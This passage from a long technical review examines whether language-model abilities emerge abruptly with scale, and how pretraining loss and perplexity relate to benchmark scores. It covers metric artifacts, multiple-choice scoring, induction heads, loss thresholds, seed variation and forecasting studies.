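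The survey is suggestive, but Berti and colleagues consider its cutoff for a jump far too strict. It required a score of 100 on a formula that gives only 8.5 to a series of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The count based on Wei's hand labels avoids that problem, but the 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all tests use those two metrics. If most do, most jumps will occur on them whether or not the metric is the cause.

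Researchers may also find jumps by chance, because BIG-Bench's roughly 220 tasks, 40 metrics and ten model families give them nearly 90,000 combinations to search.

For the third test, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo deliberately created jumps in computer vision, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only photographs rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, the count stayed near zero and then rose sharply. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed the same effect when the researchers gave credit only for classifying every character in a set correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump without any sudden change in the model. They don't show how many of the published jumps arose this way, and the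 researchers explicitly leave open the possibility that some abilities do appear abruptly.

### The wrong options on a multiple-choice test

The p^L formula doesn't cover multiple-choice tests, where the answer is often a single letter. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined those separately, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. They followed each question through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a mark:

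1. The tester takes the probability that the model gives the right option, out of everything it could write next.
2. The tester divides this by the total probability of all the options on the test.
3. The answer counts as correct if the right option has the largest share.

At each step, they measured how closely each question's result correlated with the amount of training computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions at the first step, about 40% after the second, and fewer still after the third.

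The second step is the one that weakens the link between loss and accuracy, because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4. If it splits the remaining 0.6 evenly among three wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. The loss is 0.92 in both cases, because loss depends only on the probability of the right token.

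Such differences don't cancel out over a whole test. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the mark changes only if one of them is close to overtaking the right option, so the effects need not balance. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

The right and wrong options also tend to gain probability together as models grow. A model might learn that a question calls for the name of a metal and raise the probability of every metal on the list. Wei and colleagues had seen something similar in LaMDA on three multiple-choice tasks. The loss fell for both right and wrong answers as the model grew, and accuracy rose substantially at the size where the two separated.

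This complicates the earlier critique, because a smooth curve is not necessarily predictable. The Brier score smoothed LaMDA's curves, but it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, and in the 2024 study it recovered almost none of the lost predictability. The study also weakens the evidence for the link between loss and ability that claim (a) relies on, at least for multiple-choice tests, since a model can get better at predicting right answers without choosing them more often.

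Scores can also stay flat because two opposite trends cancel out. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on the hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easy ones rose, fell and rose again. The average stayed flat while the two groups moved in opposite directions, then rose sharply when the easy questions began to improve for the second time. Wu and Lo use the separate trends to predict the scale at which the average will start to rise sharply.

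### Usefulness and forecasting

Jason Wei, the lead author of the original paper, replied to the critics in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that some jumps disappear under a softer metric but doubts that this makes them unimportant. If someone asks for 15 + 23, he argues, an answer of 37 is closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but it is still useless, and any scheme for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.

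This seems right for arithmetic, and for a computer program that a single wrong token can break. In the ten-token example, usable answers rise from about one in three to nine in ten while the loss per token falls by only 0.1. To someone using the model, the ability is new, even if nothing in the model changed abruptly. A wrong word in an essay usually matters much less. Imitating an author's style could go either way, because readers may forgive a dull phrase but not an anachronism. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo said in 2023 that they knew of no study measuring whether human judgment has thresholds of this kind.

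Wei also replied that a smooth metric would be valuable if it let researchers predict the abrupt one, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Developers had predicted GPT-4's loss on some tests from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, but some abilities were unpredictable even from models trained with half the computation.

The formula suggests that a forecaster could extrapolate the loss on the answers and convert it to accuracy, but this requires knowing what the task consists of. The computer scientist Boaz Barak compares the problem to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023). The athlete's jumps get higher gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. For many real tasks, especially ones that require a chain of reasoning, nobody knows beforehand which skills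 are needed or how good a model must be at each.

Forecasting has improved since then, mostly because researchers measure something more specific than general loss. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, run an expert's written solution through a model and measure how well the model predicts each token. One of their measures is how often the model's top prediction matches the expert's next token, with more weight on rare tokens. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the important steps in a written solution. Patel and colleagues projected such measures from early in training to predict accuracy after 18 times as much computation, with about half the error of existing methods.

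They also ranked 18 reasoning models on difficult tests. A combination of their measures had a rank correlation of 0.81 with accuracy, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. The models came from six families and had different post-training, so the low correlation for loss is not a fair test of how well perplexity predicts the abilities of base models.

Researchers can sometimes predict when a jump will happen in small models. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracked internal changes known to come before particular abilities, fixed its forecasting rule in advance, and tested it on two kinds of model it had not used before. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all ten runs of one kind and nine of the ten runs of the other. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs by timing just as well, but typically gave only 50 training steps of warning.

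The method requires knowing both the ability and its internal precursor, and the precursor alone can be misleading. In an artificial language where the precursor was useful for another reason, it gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the researchers had blocked the ability from developing. Nobody has a list of such precursors for the abilities of a frontier model.

### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

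*Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. The evidence for the other jumps varies in quality, partly because researchers call several different measures "continuous".

Wei and colleagues had already tried metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU, which counts the short word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer. The jumps on three BIG-Bench tasks remained. But BLEU reacts sharply to small errors, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed in simulations. It can give zero even to a perfect three-word answer, because the answer contains no four-word sequence. Wei's better evidence is a task of transliterating the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the loss on the correct answers still departs suddenly from its earlier trend.

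Even the probability of the right token can make a gradual change look sudden. If it rises from 0.1% to 1%, then 10%, then 100%, the loss falls by the same 2.3 at each step, but 90 of the 99.9 percentage points come in the last one. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises in this probability, both during training and across model sizes. The cutoff in accuracy can't have caused these rises, but they don't by themselves show that the loss fell sharply.

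*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that, in very small models, the log-probability of the right answer passed the midpoint of its total improvement 3 to 15 times earlier in training than the sharp rise in accuracy. This supports Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's point that accuracy hides earlier progress. But at that midpoint the models were typically right only 0 to 15% of the time, so a tester who dated the ability by log-probability would credit them with it too early.

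*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) challenges both sides. Published curves usually have one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues instead trained hundreds of small models at each size, varying only the random numbers that set their initial weights and the order of their data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some models generalizing well and others failing.

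As the models got larger, the share of successful runs grew gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model per size could see a jump or a fairly straight line, depending on luck. The runs still split into successes and failures when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token in the answer. On this account, the difference between two models can be real and abrupt even though the chance of success changes smoothly with size.

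Training hundreds of large models would cost too much, so for real language Zhao and colleagues took a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, reset its last layers to random values 80 times, and trained each version further. When 5% of the new training data came from MMLU, most versions scored close to zero because they failed to answer in the required format. At 10%, they split into two groups, and at more than 20%, all scored about as well as guessing or better. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on the answers, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the versions formed a single group (p < 0.001). The groups differed mostly in whether a version had relearned to answer a multiple-choice question properly, so the experiment is weak evidence about jumps in knowledge or reasoning.

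The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a rise in test scores that the developers could not explain. During the first trillion tokens of training, a model with 1.9 billion parameters scored about 26 on MMLU and 27 on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. Guessing gives 25 on either test. Between 1 and 1.2 trillion tokens, the scores rose to about 33 and 36, although the developers had not changed the mix of data. Learning the test format could produce such a rise, but accuracy scores alone can't confirm that.

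Evidence from large collections of models, however, counts against a fixed size at which every model gains an ability. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analyzed 1,186 published models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and scores changed gradually with size on all twelve. This does not count against jumps in individual models, since an average over thousands of models would smooth out jumps that happen at different sizes.

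Jumps appear under continuous scores in other settings. Du and colleagues (2024) found them when they tracked ability against training loss. Berti and colleagues also cite Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into web text and found sudden changes in how well models learned the facts, both as the models grew and as the share of biographies increased. The changes appeared in the loss on held-out text.

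*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) studies a less artificial example, grammar. It compares the log probabilities that models assign to paired sentences, one grammatical and one not. For most grammatical rules, the difference between the two grew over the same stretch of training in which accuracy rose. The models learned different rules at different times, but the overall training loss fell smoothly throughout and did not indicate when each rule would be learned.

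## Training experiments that track loss and ability together

To test whether abilities arrive at particular losses, researchers can train their own models, save copies called checkpoints during training, and test each one. The losses are comparable if the training text, tokenizer and architecture stay the same. The main drawback is cost, which keeps most of these models far smaller than the ones companies sell.

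### Models of different sizes with the same loss

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of text, four parts English to one part Chinese. The models ranged from 300 million to 32 billion parameters. The three main ones had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion, and each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and gave each checkpoint twelve tests, in six pairs.

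| Kind of task | English test | Chinese test | What happened as the loss fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, answered from memory | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA | Scores rose from the start |
| Choosing what probably happens next | HellaSwag | ClozeT | Scores rose from the start |
| Questions about a given passage | RACE | C3 | Scores rose from the start |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC | Scores rose from the start |
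| Exam questions | MMLU | C-Eval | Chance level until a loss of about 2.2 |
| Math word problems | GSM8K | GSM8K-Chinese | Chance level until a loss of about 2.2 |

When Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, the checkpoints of all three models fell on the same curve. A small model late in training scored about the same as a large one early in training if their losses were the same. When they plotted scores against training computation instead, the three models had separate curves on most tests.

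The researchers then trained 28 smaller models from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens each, so that every data point came from a finished model. Models with the same loss again had similar scores, regardless of their size or amount of training data. None of the 28 scored much above chance on the exam and math tests, not even one with 6 billion parameters trained on 250 billion tokens. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was trained for much longer, did score above chance. A small model can therefore have an ability that a model four times its size lacks, if the small model has reached a lower loss.

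This is good evidence for claim (a), that lower perplexity goes with more ability, but only for models trained on the same text. Du and colleagues cite an earlier study in which lower perplexity did not always bring better few-shot performance when the training text differed.

### The threshold at 2.2

Models with a loss above 2.2 (a perplexity of about 9) answered about 25% of the four-option MMLU questions correctly, no better than guessing, and scores climbed gradually as loss fell below that level. The experiment therefore supports the part of claim (b) that says an ability can be absent over a wide range of loss and then start to appear, but it does not show a sudden leap to a high score.

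Results on RACE make it less likely that the bend comes from learning the test format. Like MMLU, RACE consists of multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples in front, but scores on it rose from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the two tests differ in difficulty, since RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires the model to know it.

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct answer and with the Brier score, to check whether the scoring rule caused the threshold. Both measures showed the same threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved somewhat before the threshold, but they argue that this was not progress on the task. On four-option questions, a model can lower its average Brier score from 1.5 to 0.75 without learning anything about the questions, by giving each option 25% instead of always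 putting all its probability on option A. The models did not beat 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

They did not run this check on the math tests, which counted only exactly correct final answers, so this strict scoring could have produced or exaggerated the bend there, as in the p^L formula. The agreement between the four tests is also less striking than it looks, because GSM8K-Chinese is a translation of GSM8K.

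Du and colleagues propose to define emergence by loss. An ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss don't have it and models with lower pretraining loss do. In symbols, performance above chance is

f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the loss, η is the threshold, and f rises as the loss falls. This definition does not require the change to be abrupt. It also explains why the same ability can seem to depend on size. For a fixed amount of training text, they use the scaling law

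L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where N is the number of parameters, N₀ and α are constants, and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model. The loss gets down to the threshold only if

N ≥ N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Suppose, for illustration, that L∞ is 1.7 and α is 0.34. An ability with a loss threshold of 2.0 then needs 4.5 times as many parameters as one with a threshold of 2.2. Lowering the threshold by another 0.2, to 1.8, multiplies the number of parameters needed by a further 25. Abilities with evenly spaced loss thresholds would appear further and further apart as models grow.

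The results are mixed for claim (c), that a given drop in loss is worth more when the loss is already low. On TriviaQA and HellaSwag, loss and test scores had an almost straight-line relationship, with a correlation of −0.994. Equal drops in loss added about as many correct answers early as late, while cutting the reducible loss by the same percentage added fewer each time. On the four harder tests, a drop from 2.4 to 2.3 added nothing, but a drop of the same size below 2.2 raised the score. The value of a small gain depended on how close the loss was to the test's threshold.

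These models are small by present standards. The largest has less than a fifth of GPT-3's parameters, although its long training used about 4.8 × 10²³ operations (at the usual estimate of six per parameter per token), one and a half times GPT-3's total. Frontier developers passed this range years ago. The value of 2.2 also applies only to this tokenizer and mixture of text, so it can't be applied to another company's loss curve. Du and colleagues warn that larger models may not reach any new thresholds. They did find similar bends on three BIG-Bench tasks. The link between loss and score also held, with one exception, in two families of models trained by others, but neither family had the data to test the threshold.

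### The same pattern in a much smaller experiment

Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, tested the idea on an artificial task. Their data are sequences of points in five dimensions. Within each sequence, the same rotation takes each point to the next. They cut several sequences into segments, interleaved the segments, and put a label before each one to identify its sequence. When a label reappears, the model has to continue that sequence from where it broke off. The labels are reassigned in every example, so a model can't memorize which sequence each one refers to.

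The researchers trained four models, with 212,000 to 10.7 million parameters. The larger ones learned the task from fewer examples, but the differences mostly disappeared when the models were compared at the same loss. At a loss of a little over 0.1, all four began to continue a resumed sequence correctly after seeing its first new point. At about 0.065, they learned to predict that first point from the label alone. In one comparison, the smallest model learned this at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others.

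The loss here is average squared error, not cross-entropy, so the experiment doesn't measure perplexity. But the ability also appeared abruptly under squared error, a continuous score, and the experiment repeats the main finding of Du and colleagues in a very different setting. Two parts of what looks like one skill also appeared at different losses. When Daniels and colleagues gave the model the label of the wrong sequence, its first prediction was wrong, but its later predictions were about as good as before. The model used the label only for the first point and predicted the rest from the points themselves.

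They looked for the same split in OLMo 2, an openly published language model with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two Spanish sentences marked "X:", with English translations marked "Y:", and then a third Spanish sentence to translate. The model's accuracy on the first token of the translation rose sharply at around 50,000 training steps. Its accuracy on the second token, given the first, was higher and improved more gradually. When the researchers replaced "X" and "Y" with "Spanish" and "English", the gap between the two accuracies disappeared. The model could already translate, but the examples marked "X" and "Y" had not prompted it to do so. A tester who used only those labels would have concluded that the ability appeared later than it did, and any loss threshold based on that date would have been too low.

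### Changes that show up in the loss curve

In the quantization model, each new skill changes the average loss too little to see. Some skills do change it visibly, and in two of these cases researchers have found what changed inside the language model.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head continues patterns that have already occurred in the text. If "Marguerite Vance" appears on the first page and "Marguerite" appears again on the second, the head makes "Vance" more likely. It takes two heads in different layers:

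1. The first head copies information about each token to the token after it, so that "Vance" carries a note that "Marguerite" came before.
2. The second head, the induction head proper, searches for a token with a note that matches the current token. It finds the earlier "Vance" and raises the probability of "Vance" as the next token.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, even ones the model has never seen together. Olsson and colleagues suspect that looser versions, which also match similar tokens, account for most of what models learn from their prompts. Few-shot prompting depends on this kind of learning.

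"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures how much a model benefits from context as its average loss on the 500th token of a passage minus its average loss on the 50th. A more negative score means a greater benefit. Across 34 models, the score improved sharply during a short period early in training, when induction heads formed, and the overall training loss showed a bump at the same time. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, didn't show this sharp improvement. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the benefit of context.

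Olsson and colleagues call their evidence causal for small attention-only models and mostly correlational for large models. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) gives a cleaner example, using an artificial task with two possible labels in each prompt. The network first learned to pick one of the two labels at random. Then, as induction heads formed, the loss fell suddenly to almost zero and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

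Learning induction leaves a visible bump in the loss curve because names and phrases recur in almost every long text, so the skill helps on a large share of tokens. A skill that matters for one token in 10,000 would leave no visible bump. A smooth loss curve late in a frontier model's training is therefore no evidence that sudden gains in skill have stopped.

The second case is grammar. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. In all three runs, the loss dropped steeply between 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. At the start of the drop, some attention heads began to specialize in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Both changes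 were also abrupt under continuous measures.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the heads were necessary by adding a penalty to the loss whenever the model attended to grammatically related words. Models trained with this penalty never developed the grammatical ability. This is stronger evidence than timing alone, though it comes from only three runs.

The penalized models' loss also dropped suddenly, at around 6,000 steps. Chen and colleagues think that these models had found another strategy for predicting words, one that normally competes with grammar. So even a sudden drop in loss does not show which ability caused it.

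### Identical runs with different abilities

If loss determined ability, two runs with the same architecture, data and loss would have the same abilities. Zhao and colleagues, whose small models split into a group that could add longer numbers and a group that couldn't, also compared loss across runs. The 80 versions of their partly reset Qwen model split into groups by MMLU score, but their training losses formed a single smooth distribution.

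Another of their experiments suggests why. They trained small models on artificial English sentences, some of which the model had to turn into questions. For "The dog that can swim does bark," the correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front and gives "Does the dog that can swim bark?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can the dog that swim does bark?" Both rules gave the same answer for every question in the training data, so a model could predict those questions equally well with either. On test sentences where the rules differ, most of the six-layer models followed the correct rule every time, and some followed the wrong one every time. Three-layer models typically got about 70% right, because they applied neither rule consistently.

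The average loss doesn't measure how a model handles cases that the training text leaves open. How much this matters for a frontier model depends on how many cases its very large and varied training text leaves open. That number is probably smaller than in these experiments, where the researchers created the ambiguity on purpose.

Random differences also affect when a model gains an ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports on ten runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated series of numbers. All ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. Runs of the same size learned the task at widely different points in training, though larger models learned it earlier on average.

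The researchers then took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that could do a task and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. This gave the earlier checkpoint most of the ability. It had lacked little besides the right attention patterns, which would explain how a small internal change could make a large difference to one task. However, each task in the main analysis was a single prompt, so the results concern very narrow skills.

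This scatter is compatible with the tidy curves that Du and colleagues found. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the total score hardly changes if a model learns some skills early and others late. Loss can therefore predict a broad score well even if it predicts individual abilities poorly. A company that trains one frontier model can't repeat the training 80 times to find out which abilities arose by chance.

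### Equal loss near the floor

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) studied models with almost no reducible loss left. They generated artificial text from sources with known probabilities, including a random grammar and an existing language model restricted to 2,000 tokens, so they could calculate the entropy floor exactly. Like Chen and colleagues, they mostly trained models that fill in hidden words.

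Models whose losses had settled near the minimum still differed on downstream tasks. Accuracy kept rising with further training after the loss had stopped improving. Larger models outscored smaller ones with almost the same loss by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on three kinds of text. The way a model was trained also affected its downstream performance, as in these results for the random grammar, where the tasks were to identify parts of a sentence's hidden structure.

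| Model | Loss (the floor is 3.196) | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm downstream performance | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has a perfect loss but the worst accuracy. In these tests, the researchers trained a simple classifier on a model's internal representations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. The lookup table's only internal representations are the probabilities themselves. An ordinary model represents the structure of the sentence to predict it, and the classifier can use that information.

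Liu and colleagues link the differences to flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Even after the loss reaches its floor, training keeps changing the weights because each new example is still partly unpredictable. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, this noise moves a model toward flatter solutions among those with equal loss. In the experiments, flatter models did better on downstream tasks.

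The result matters for models with high scores, because differences in loss become too small to separate them while other differences remain. But it concerns what people can get out of a model by training it further or reading its internals. Two base models that give the same probabilities to every possible text will write the same things in response to the same prompts, whatever their internal representations. Du and colleagues reply that their own tests use prompts without further training, and that current large models are, in their view, far from the lowest possible loss. Liu and colleagues also say that reaching this minimum on real data is currently computationally infeasible.

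### When longer pretraining makes the finished model worse

Companies train their base models further, so differences that don't show in a base model's predictions can affect the finished product. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave the same kinds of post-training to checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The base model kept improving on all their tests up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After instruction tuning, though, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower on following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% lower on several standard tests. It did about as well as a version with half as much pretraining.

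These checkpoints came from a single run, and the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments to the weights, was different at each one. To rule this out as the cause, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. When they then added random noise to the weights, the same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models with longer pretraining. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate also raised perplexity more in those models. More pretraining improved the base model but also made it more fragile, and beyond some point the added fragility outweighed the improvement.

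A lower learning rate during fine-tuning sometimes prevented the damage, but the model then learned less from the new data. Springer and colleagues also note that their results don't contradict Liu's finding that extra training helps after the loss has settled, since pretraining on web text rarely reaches that point.

This is direct evidence that a base model with lower loss can lead to a worse finished model. But the differences are only a few percent, and OLMo-7B showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens. At that point, the smaller model had trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter and OLMo-7B on about 430. Meta's Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, is in between at about 1,900. Companies seldom publish the parameter or token counts of their frontier models, so outsiders can't tell how close those models are to the point where more pretraining starts to hurt.

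## Comparisons across published models

Controlled training is expensive, but anyone can download finished models, measure their loss on the same text and give them the same tests. These models are larger and more varied than the ones researchers train for experiments. They also differ in training text, tokenizer and design, so the comparisons are less clean. They bear on three questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others:

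- Does lower loss pick out the better of two models?
- Does loss predict a model's average score over many tests?
- Does loss predict when models will gain one particular new ability?

### Loss and average scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 base models from many developers, with 1.3 billion to 72 billion parameters. They measured loss on recent web pages, GitHub code and mathematics papers that the models were unlikely to have trained on. They reported it in bits per character, which, like bits per byte, corrects for differences between tokenizers. They also gave every model the same 1,900 tokens of context, because a longer context lowers the loss. They compared the losses with scores on twelve benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics.

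The correlation between average loss and average score was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. Within each of the three areas it was about −0.95. The average scores were typically 3.1 percentage points away from the fitted line. Two models with unusual designs, Mixtral and Jamba, fit the coding trend as well as the others did.

This is strong evidence that loss predicts average scores and can rank models whose predicted scores are far apart. Loss is less useful for ranking models with similar predicted scores. If deviations from the line are independent and normally distributed, a model with a predicted lead of 10 points is actually ahead about 99% of the time, compared with about 68% for a predicted lead of 2 points.

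Scores on individual benchmarks also correlated with loss more strongly than Huang and colleagues had expected. The correlation was −0.95 on TriviaQA, −0.89 on MMLU and −0.88 on HellaSwag, where most models scored above 80% and had little room to differ. The strength of the correlation depended on how well the text used to measure loss matched the benchmark. When the researchers measured loss on textbooks instead of web pages, the correlation with MMLU strengthened to −0.93. The correlation was much weaker between mathematics scores and loss on web pages, and between knowledge scores and loss on code.

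Huang and colleagues left the three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because they found signs that the models had trained on questions from two of the benchmarks. All three scored above the line. The exclusion is reasonable, but a developer can raise a score this way without a matching fall in loss. A more important limit is that the study includes only well-trained models, because weaker ones score too close to chance. Huang and colleagues say their conclusions may not hold for abilities that have not yet emerged, so the straight line is not evidence of when a new ability will appear.

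The linear relationship between loss and benchmark scores may also be part of a curve. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the coding comparison with newer models and found no clear linear relationship. Some models lost points because of how they formatted their answers. On one test, StarCoder2-3B gave 136 answers from which the scoring program could extract no code. The researchers trained every model briefly on the same 4,995 examples to teach the expected format, which cut the number of such answers to one. They also added more programming languages, and tasks such as repairing and explaining code. After these changes, the logarithm of the overall score had a correlation of −0.956 with loss.

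When the logarithm of the score is linear in the loss, equal drops in loss multiply the score by the same factor. If one drop raises a model's score from 20 to 30 points, the next equal drop raises it from 30 to 45. This supports claim (c), that the same drop in loss raises the score more when the loss is already low, though the curve must flatten before the score reaches 100. Xuyang and colleagues explain the earlier result by noting that the curve looks straight over a short range.

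The fits for individual task types were clearly worse than the overall fit. On one multilingual test, the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenCoder model beat the 8-billion-parameter version solely because it did better in C and C++.

### A formula for the average, and why averaging helps

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models of their own, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of text. They related the average error rate on downstream tasks to the loss L by

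Err(L) = ε − k × exp(−γL)

where ε, k and γ are positive constants fitted to the data. Because perplexity is exp(L), this is the same as

Err = ε − k × perplexity^(−γ)

The earlier formula, which gives an accuracy of p^L on an answer of L tokens, is the special case where ε = k = 1 and γ = L.

This curve also gets steeper as loss falls. If γ were 2, for example, a drop from 2.5 to 2.4 would reduce the error rate 2.7 times as much as a drop from 3.0 to 2.9. The curve therefore supports claim (c) for average scores, at least when "a given gain" means a drop of the same size in loss.

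Gadre and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to six smaller models and predicting the results of one with 6.9 billion parameters, which took 20 times as much computation as the six together. The table shows the difference between the predicted and actual error rates as a percentage of the actual rates.

| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
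|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

The average is far easier to predict than its parts, mostly because errors on different tasks partly cancel. Suppose each task's score deviates from its trend with a standard deviation of s, and the deviations on any two tasks have a correlation of ρ. The average of n tasks then deviates by

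s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With 17 tasks, s = 4 points and independent deviations (ρ = 0), the result is about 1 point. With ρ = 0.2, it is about 2 points, and adding more tasks hardly reduces it. Deviations could be correlated if, for instance, a model handles a prompt format badly on every test that uses it.

Averaging also hides jumps, as in the quantization model. If one score rises from 0 to 50 while the other 16 do not change, the average increases by only 3 points. A formula can therefore predict the average well but fail to predict a new ability.

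The choice of tasks makes this more likely. Gadre and colleagues picked the 17 tasks from a set of 46 because at least one model with about 154 million parameters already scored 10 points above chance on each. The most accurate predictions were also partly luck. When the researchers removed the largest of the six models from the fit, the prediction error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

### One task at a time

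In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined all 46 tasks and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. They sorted the other 28 into five patterns.

| Pattern | What happens to the score as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction |
| Noisy | It improves, with wide scatter |
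| Trendless | It shows no clear relationship with loss |
| Breakthrough | It stays low and then rises sharply |

Only the breakthrough pattern looks like a new ability. The other patterns are more ordinary failures of prediction, and some may disappear with larger models or better tests. Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with results from another group's models. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, showed a clean trend instead of a nonmonotonic one in the other group's data, where the questions had more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless there because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. The 39% figure therefore applies to one set of fairly small models and one way of testing them.

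*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the disagreement to prompts and scoring. When models answered MMLU questions with only a letter, training compute explained 28% of the variation in their loss on the answers. When the score covered both the letter and the full text of the option, compute explained 61%, and the best accuracy was almost the same (81.3%, compared with 82.0% for the letter alone). With this second format, accuracy followed an S-shaped curve as the loss on the answers fell. The same curve fit Llama 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2, model families that were not used to derive it.

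This is a good result for a test that earlier researchers had described as unpredictable. But the method uses loss on MMLU's own answers, so to apply it to a new ability, a forecaster would need a test of that ability and models good enough to calibrate the curve. Perplexity on general text is a less direct measure of the ability.

Scores on some tests follow perplexity closely because the tests measure nearly the same thing. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) reports that the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was 0.77 on HellaSwag, 0.45 on WinoGrande and 0.20 on BoolQ. On HellaSwag, the tester adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each possible ending and takes the most likely ending as the model's answer. WinoGrande's makers removed questions that a model could answer from word statistics alone, and a BoolQ answer depends on a single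 token.

### How the training text changes the relationship

A model's loss on one text can predict its loss on another, including the answers to a test. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found that a shifted power law describes the relationship:

L_test ≈ K × (L_train − E_train)^κ + E_test

E_train and E_test are the lowest losses that models of this kind could reach on the two texts, and K and κ are constants. Halving the reducible loss on the training text also halves it on the test text if κ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if κ is 2.

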